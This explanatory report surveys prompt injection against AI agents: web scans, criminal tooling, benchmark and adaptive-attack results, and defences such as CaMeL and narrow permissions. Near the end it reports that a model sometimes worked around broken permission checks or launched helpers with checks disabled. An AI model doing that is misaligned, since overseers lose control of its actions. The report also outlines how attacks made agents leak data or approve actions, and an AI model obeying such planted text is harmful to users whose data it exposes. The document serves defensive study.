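Khodayari and colleagues searched half of a large public web archive from October 2025, about 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude articles and tutorials about prompt injection. Confirmed injections appeared on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight in every million. Site owners had written about 81% of the injections, and only 1.8% came through comments and other user posts, the route used for TicketOracle's planted review.

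Two further sources brought the researchers' total to 15,387 injections. More than half tried to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Thousands more were defensive injections, such as instructions not to reuse personal information or tests to expose automated visitors. Thirteen tried to steal data. The researchers also tested injections on 13 models in a summarising task, and the models complied at most 8% of the time.

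Google reported similar results in April 2026 from monthly copies of the same archive. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few attempts at theft or destruction, mostly crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could be a small number of cases.

The two studies agree, but they share a source, so they aren't fully independent. Neither covers private email, support tickets or company documents, where most of the attacks in the table would take place. Their searches for familiar phrases would also miss a text like EchoLeak's, which never mentioned an AI. The scans are good evidence that crude attacks on web pages are rare, but weak evidence about targeted ones.

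*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reaches the more alarming conclusion that attackers have "actively weaponized" indirect injection. Its main example is a scam page for military glasses, with hidden text telling an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The page was part of a real scam, so it shows criminal intent. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack fooling an ad reviewer in real use, and it rates severity by what attackers intended rather than what they achieved.

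Criminals have also begun selling tools that put hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported in July 2026 that sellers on closed forums were offering them, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Calendar invitations suit this attack because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts, and an assistant may then read them while summarising the day. One of the PDFs may not work, because it hides its instruction in a part of the file that Proofpoint isn't sure an agent would process.

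Advertising a product doesn't show that it works. Proofpoint thinks most attackers haven't changed their methods because deceiving people is still profitable. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still described several of the techniques as experimental and noted that Proofpoint had not established that they were widely used.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026), by contrast, describes break-ins by a criminal group that Google's investigators call UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP according to SecurityWeek. The group tampered with widely used software packages. Its malware took tokens from the memory of machines running GitHub Actions, and the group used them to publish altered packages that passed automated trust checks. The malware also placed or changed files in the hidden folders that coding assistants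 use, where it was less likely to attract attention. The group then collected logins for AI tools and sold them to other criminals.

Infosecurity Magazine also reports that extortionists stole models, prompts and source code from organisations in technology, healthcare and other fields in the second quarter of 2026, and threatened to publish them. These accounts show criminals attacking AI systems for profit on a considerable scale, mostly by stealing credentials and data and tampering with packages. Nothing in them suggests that the attackers had to manipulate a model. At least one of the Langflow flaws that CISA officially lists as under attack also required no such manipulation.

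### Who writes the record

Security companies found or demonstrated at least 11 of the 17 attacks in the table, and most of these companies sell products to detect or prevent such attacks. Their commercial interest influences which cases become public. A company has little reason to publish a failed attempt to break an assistant, and an attack through an AI agent gets more attention than an ordinary stolen password. This doesn't make the technical findings false, and in many cases the affected vendor confirmed the flaw by fixing it.

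Statistics are easier to slant than demonstrations. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), a contributed article, repeats a figure from the security company Check Point that detections of longer malicious injection texts rose roughly fivefold. Detections can rise because attackers are busier, but also because a company has more customers, a better detector or more researchers running tests. The article also cites a survey by Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, that measured worry rather than actual incidents. In that survey, 97% of 300 business leaders expected a serious incident involving AI agents within a year.

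News reports can add to the effect. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says the open web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents when it introduces Google's scan and a separate search by the security company Forcepoint. That wording suggests far more traps than eight pages in a million.

A record like this can also understate the problem. Companies that lose data often prefer to keep quiet, and vendors who report no evidence of exploitation have reputations to protect. Some attacks, like the one on ServiceNow, leave little evidence. In the Arkose survey, only 26% of the leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

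Academic work, such as the study by Khodayari and colleagues, is a useful check because academics have less to sell. Statements that go against a company's interest are useful too. Google and Proofpoint both sell security products, yet both reported finding little advanced or large-scale use of prompt injection, which makes that finding more credible than the warnings that came with it. Investigators called in after a break-in see different cases from researchers looking for a demonstration. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws partly on such investigations by Mandiant, but these cover only organisations that noticed the break-in and asked for help.

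## Which defences would have stopped these attacks

Nine of the 17 attacks compared above needed prompt injection, so a model that never obeyed planted text would have stopped at most nine. It would probably have stopped fewer, because in SearchLeak and AgentForger the attacker's instructions reached the model as the user's own request, and the model could not distinguish them from instructions the user had written. Resistance to prompt injection would still have made most of the nine attacks harder, and AI companies now publish detailed measurements of this resistance.

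### Resistant models and filters

Developers can train a model on attacks, rewarding it for continuing the user's task. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that this is difficult because people can write only a limited range of attacks by hand. A model that learns to resist the ones that fooled earlier versions may still fall for a new attack in the same situation. Google therefore trained Gemini on a much wider range of attacks and scenarios.

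Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1, describes two filters that add protection around the model. A "probe" checks the result of each tool call for text that looks like a planted instruction, before the model acts on it. A second classifier checks the model's own tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto mode combines them, so an attack has to get past both.

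One of the card's tests uses attacks that people submitted to public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. The company selected 1,804 that worked on several models, with goals such as stealing data or making payments. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of fooling Fable 5.1 in one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the hardest to fool, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

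OpenAI has published similar figures for GPT-5.6, which has also since been replaced. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, about 0.05% of direct attacks on the Sol version succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks that hid instructions in content the model reads. These are shares of all attempts, so they can't be compared with Gray Swan's 15-attempt figures.

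Scores on such tests can also change when the attacks do. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% failure rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. In the September card, the rate for the same model is 4.8%. Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios in the meantime, but the model's other safeguards were set up differently, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

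### Why attackers who adapt do better

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can change the wording after seeing the result of each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) measured the difference for two prompt-based defences. "Spotlighting" uses markers to tell the model which text to trust, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that revised its attempts succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

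In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Google DeepMind with much newer models. They built 100 scenarios in which a model has tools from two unrelated fields. In one, a user asks for a tutoring session, and the booking tool's response contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the model records a particular blood pressure and heart rate with a health-tracking tool. The researchers chose harmless goals like this so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising that an action was dangerous.

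The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents working in pairs. Each could test 20 texts, see how close the target came to the desired tool call, and share notes with the others. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which they found a working attack.

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
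| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared invulnerable until it faced an equally capable attacker, which was better than weaker attackers at making its tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. Friendly Fire similarly presented a malicious script as part of a security check.

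Gemini 3.7 Flash failed in 94% of these scenarios, compared with 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed attacks. The tests also differed in other ways, including the tasks, the number of attempts and the harm involved, so we can't attribute the whole gap to adaptation. Based on a study of 14 models, Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, proposes addressing such problems by using adaptive attacks and isolating individual variables.

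The 34% figure for Gemini 4 Argon probably overstates the danger to a typical user, because Google switched off the defences outside the model and the attacker received a score after every try. An attacker who emails a Copilot user gets no such feedback. The test is more realistic for a public chatbot, or for the passport agent that TrendAI attacked, where a stranger can keep trying and see the results.

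Anthropic's coding tests use a different design. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against the newest models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering.

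| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The probes helped in every case, but even with them on, the newer attacker found at least one working attack in 36 of Fable 5.1's 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers don't know the exact target in advance and risk being detected if they try repeatedly.

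Fable 5.1's results show that a safeguard against one danger can make another worse. To stop people from using the model for hacking, a separate filter passes suspicious requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It did so for about 64% of requests in the newer test, and every successful attack was on the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the filter may have passed on the most dangerous ones.

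Average success rates also hide large differences between tasks. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Fable 5.1 with probes and the older attacker, *p* is 2.05% and *k* is 200, which gives about a 98% chance of at least one successful attack. But the attacker broke only 18 of the 40 scenarios, or 45%. Some tasks must therefore be much easier to attack than others, and a company needs to know which kind it has given its agent.

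A model's resistance to attack also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in TicketOracle. VentureBeat reports that it also withstood 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

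A current model with filters would probably have stopped the versions of the Supabase and Cline attacks that researchers used on older models, though a determined attacker might have found new wording. Neither the model nor the filters would have helped against Drift, ShadowMQ or Muse, because the attackers didn't need the model to obey them.

### Checks in ordinary software

Ordinary software can check a model's output without interpreting the attacker's wording. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in the application's own code. It checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

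The result is impressive, but the filter's task was fairly easy because the application can know what its own secrets look like, whereas a stolen board presentation may look like any other text. Such a filter checks replies and would need separate rules for tool calls, since an agent can delete a record and then write a harmless reply.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the more general rule of treating whatever the model writes as untrusted input. The right handling depends on where the text goes. A web page should display it as text, a command-line tool should receive it as separate arguments, and a database should receive values through placeholders. The following table applies several such checks to the cases.

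| Check | Attack it would have stopped | Attack it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Display model output only as text from the first character | SearchLeak, and the script on DeepSeek's site | ReLeak's use of Copilot's program sandbox |
| Pass arguments separately from commands | aws-mcp-server | Friendly Fire, where the agent chose to run a script |
| Check every web address before fetching it | TicketOracle | llms.txt, where the addresses came from real companies |
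| Check the user's right to each record | The chatbot that revealed other people's orders | EchoLeak, where the employee could open the files |
| Give the agent a read-only database login | The encryption of customers' email addresses | Theft through a reply the attacker can see |
| Limit outgoing connections | IDEsaster's theft through web requests | SearchLeak, where Bing passed the data on |

TicketOracle's stricter prompt contained a list of permitted addresses, but a planted review caused Llama to ignore it. Enforcing the same list in the fetching tool instead would have stopped the attack on every model. The tool would compare the requested address with the list, look up which machine it leads to, and refuse anything on the internal network. It would have to repeat these checks after every redirect, because a permitted site can redirect to a forbidden one.

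For access to records, the software, not the model, should take the customer's identity from the login and add it to the query. The model can then look up orders but can't choose which customer's. This would also have protected the passport agent, which needed access only to the current customer's record. The database can also enforce this rule, provided the agent's login isn't exempt from it. In the Supabase demonstration, the login was exempt.

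A read-only login would have stopped the Supabase attack at its last step, when the agent copied the tokens into a ticket. Such a login is safer than the read-only mode in Anthropic's old PostgreSQL server, which an attacker could switch off with another command, because the database rejects any write from a login without write permission. But the agent could still read the tokens, so the company should also deny it access to the table that holds them.

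Outgoing connections are harder to restrict because most agents need some. EchoLeak and SearchLeak got past Microsoft's list of permitted sites by using permitted services that contacted other sites on request. Such a list therefore has to exclude any service that forwards data to an address the user chooses. In a similar example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sandbox that permits email still lets an attacker send private data in a plausible message.

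Limits on incoming connections might have helped with Drift, if Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's known internet addresses. But the attackers had been inside the cloud environment where Drift ran, so they might have been able to send their requests from there.

Willison (2026) endorses advice to run coding agents in a sandbox, restrict their outgoing connections, monitor them, and keep login keys and personal folders out of their reach. He was discussing an attack in which the agent's surroundings caused the harm, without the agent obeying a malicious instruction. A sandbox limits the damage whatever the cause, so it would also have limited the damage from Friendly Fire. Muse already had a sandbox, but the researchers escaped from it through a flaw in the operating system.

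### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

Each check above covers a single action. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, also limits how untrusted text can influence the order of actions and the data they use. It works without changing the model, so a company can use it with a model it can't retrain.

Suppose a support worker asks, "Tell the customer in ticket 412 when their order will arrive." A first model, which sees this request but not the ticket, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

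```
ticket = get_ticket(412)
order = extract(ticket, "order number")
date = get_delivery_date(order)
send_email(to=customer_on_file(412), text=date)
```

CaMeL then runs the program as follows:

1. Ordinary software fetches the ticket and labels its text as coming from an outsider.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns an order number. The software labels this number as coming from the ticket.
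3. The software looks up the delivery date and records who is allowed to see it.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. The address must come from the customer file, and that customer must be allowed to see the date. If not, the software stops or asks the worker.

The ticket might also contain an instruction to email the whole customer database to a stranger. Even if that instruction fully controls the second model's output, the model can only return a value for the order number and can't add a line to the program. It could still return somebody else's order number, which is why the last check is necessary.

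In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Losing about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do seems reasonable for an agent with access to customer records, although a company also has to write the security rules and keep them up to date.

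The guarantee covers only what the rules cover. An attacker can still make the second model write a false summary, and CaMeL can't detect that it is false. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that even restricted Python has features that make it difficult to prove in advance where data can go, such as errors that change which line runs next.

CaMeL would have stopped the Supabase attack, because a program for listing tickets contains no step that reads the token table. It would also have stopped Cline's agent from installing anything if the program only read the issue and wrote a reply. But in SearchLeak and AgentForger, the attacker supplied the request that CaMeL would have turned into a program, so only its rules about data could have helped. Friendly Fire is difficult because an agent that investigates unfamiliar code has to decide what to do next from what it reads, so nobody can write the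 whole program in advance.

### Simpler designs for agents

Many tasks don't need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. In June 2025 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described six patterns for agents in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All of them give up some flexibility so that an agent can't take a consequential action because of untrusted text it has read:

- **Action selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see their results. A bank's chatbot could offer to block a card this way.
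- **Plan then execute:** the model chooses its tool calls before reading anything untrusted. A planted instruction can change the contents of an email but can't add another email.
- **Map and reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. One malicious CV then can't affect the assessment of the others.
- **Two models:** one plans and calls tools, while the other reads untrusted text and can't call any.
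- **Code then execute:** the model writes a program before reading the data, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation:** the software removes text that the model no longer needs, such as the user's original wording after it has produced a database query.

Cline could have used a model without tools to read each report and choose one label from a list, such as "bug" or "question", and ordinary software could have applied it. An attacker's title might have led to the wrong label, but it couldn't have started a program. But Cline also wanted the agent to analyse reports and write replies, and it would have had to give up some of that. A coding assistant loses more under these patterns, because its work is mostly reading files and deciding what to do about them.

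Other designs from 2025 also put the protection outside the model. Kurakin and colleagues group CaMeL with FIDES, which also tracks where data comes from and who may see it, and Conseca, which uses a language model to write the security rules. Automating this could make such systems easier to adopt, but a mistaken rule would let an attack through just as a missing one would. Kurakin and colleagues, whose work is on testing models, conclude that companies shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone.

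### Narrow and short-lived permissions

A company can also limit what an agent can do if other defences fail. The agent could receive a key that lets it read only ticket 412 and expires after ten minutes, instead of holding a permanent key to the ticket system. A separate program would issue the key when the worker makes the request, so text in a ticket couldn't lead the agent to request a broader one.

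The time limit and the narrow scope help against different attacks. At Cline, about two weeks passed between the likely theft of the publishing token and its use, so a token that lasted an hour would have expired. At Cloudflare, the thieves copied the support cases in just over three minutes. A short-lived token would hardly have slowed them, especially since Drift also held refresh tokens. A token without permission to read old support cases would have prevented that theft.

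Narrow permissions would have helped in more of the cases, including ServiceNow and Supabase, than any improvement to the models. They would have done less against EchoLeak, because an assistant that searches an employee's mail and files needs broad access. They also wouldn't have prevented anyone from mining cryptocurrency on a Ray cluster, because the cluster was meant to run programs.

### Approval where the attacker can't answer

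Some actions are serious enough that a person should confirm them. ServiceNow's confirmation step failed because the attacker could answer it in the same conversation. A safer version would work in four steps:

1. Ordinary software holds the tool call before it runs.
2. It sends the request to a separate page or phone app, where the person has to log in independently.
3. The page shows the exact action and values, such as "give the administrator role to this account", taken from the tool call. It doesn't show the model's own description, which an attacker could influence.
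4. The approval applies only to that action. If the agent changes any value, the software has to ask again.

The real administrator would then have received an unexpected question about a new account. The software must also keep the approval settings where the agent can't change them. AgentForger switched them off through ordinary conversation, and several attacks on Kiro worked by editing files the agent could write to.

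This separation is useful even without an attacker, because a check that an agent can disable is unreliable. Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses from internal use, its model worked around broken permission checks or started helper agents with the checks disabled. It did so while trying to finish the user's task.

People also tire of approval prompts, as AI Now warned, so these are best reserved for actions that are rare and hard to undo. Auto mode uses a classifier instead of a person for the rest. In Anthropic's browser tests, none of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded with auto mode on, compared with 2.64% without safeguards. But Friendly Fire had bypassed the same mode in Claude Code on earlier models, so a classifier is a weak substitute for a person when the stakes are high.

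Requiring approval for actions wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak or SearchLeak. The data left when a browser loaded an image, which people don't usually think of as an action that needs permission.

### Repairing old software sooner

Patching would have stopped a different group of attacks, including those on ShadowMQ servers, unpatched copies of the PostgreSQL connector and the browser inside Muse. For Muse, the makers first had to learn about the flaws. In other cases, a fix was available but users hadn't installed it.

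Delay in patching has become more dangerous because AI systems can now turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 serious flaws, made public between June and August 2026, in V8, the part of Chromium that runs web pages' scripts. With special access for security work, the model did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at using the flaws to run its own code. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit chain. OpenAI was reporting both to the maintainers.

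Defenders can use the same abilities. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to secure critical software. According to the September system card, Fable 5.1 also lets general users search source code for vulnerabilities. In November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding bugs.

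The speed at which fixes reach users partly determines whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. An attacker needs one working exploit, whereas a company has to find the affected machines, test the update and install it. In the Langflow and LMDeploy cases, attackers moved much faster than companies typically install fixes. Companies could shorten the delay by keeping a list of the AI servers and connectors they run, including copied code, and by updating those exposed to the internet first. They should also run AI code reviewers in a sandbox, since the AI Now Institute showed that untrusted code can be used to attack the agent reviewing it.

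Patches would not have helped with the Supabase login that was exempt from access rules, the overshared files in SharePoint or the tokens stolen from Drift, because a patch can't correct a decision about who may see what.

### Industrial systems that can't simply stop

Some old software is difficult to patch. One example is operational technology (OT), the equipment and software that control physical systems such as pumps, power stations and production lines. It may stay in use for decades, and operators often can't restart it without interrupting a service. None of the 17 attacks involved OT, but companies are starting to connect AI to it.

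On 3 December 2025 CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefits justify those risks, test and govern it, keep people in charge, and have a safe way to continue if the AI fails. They also warn against leaving safety decisions to language models.

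One of their technical suggestions is to send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in. A model can then study a pump's readings and warn that a bearing is wearing out, but it has no tool for changing the pump's speed, so even a successful prompt injection couldn't operate the pump directly.

The attacker might still make the model give an engineer false advice, so the engineer needs a way to check the pump's readings without the AI. The pump also needs conventional safety controls that shut it down at a dangerous pressure, regardless of the engineer's decision or the model's output.
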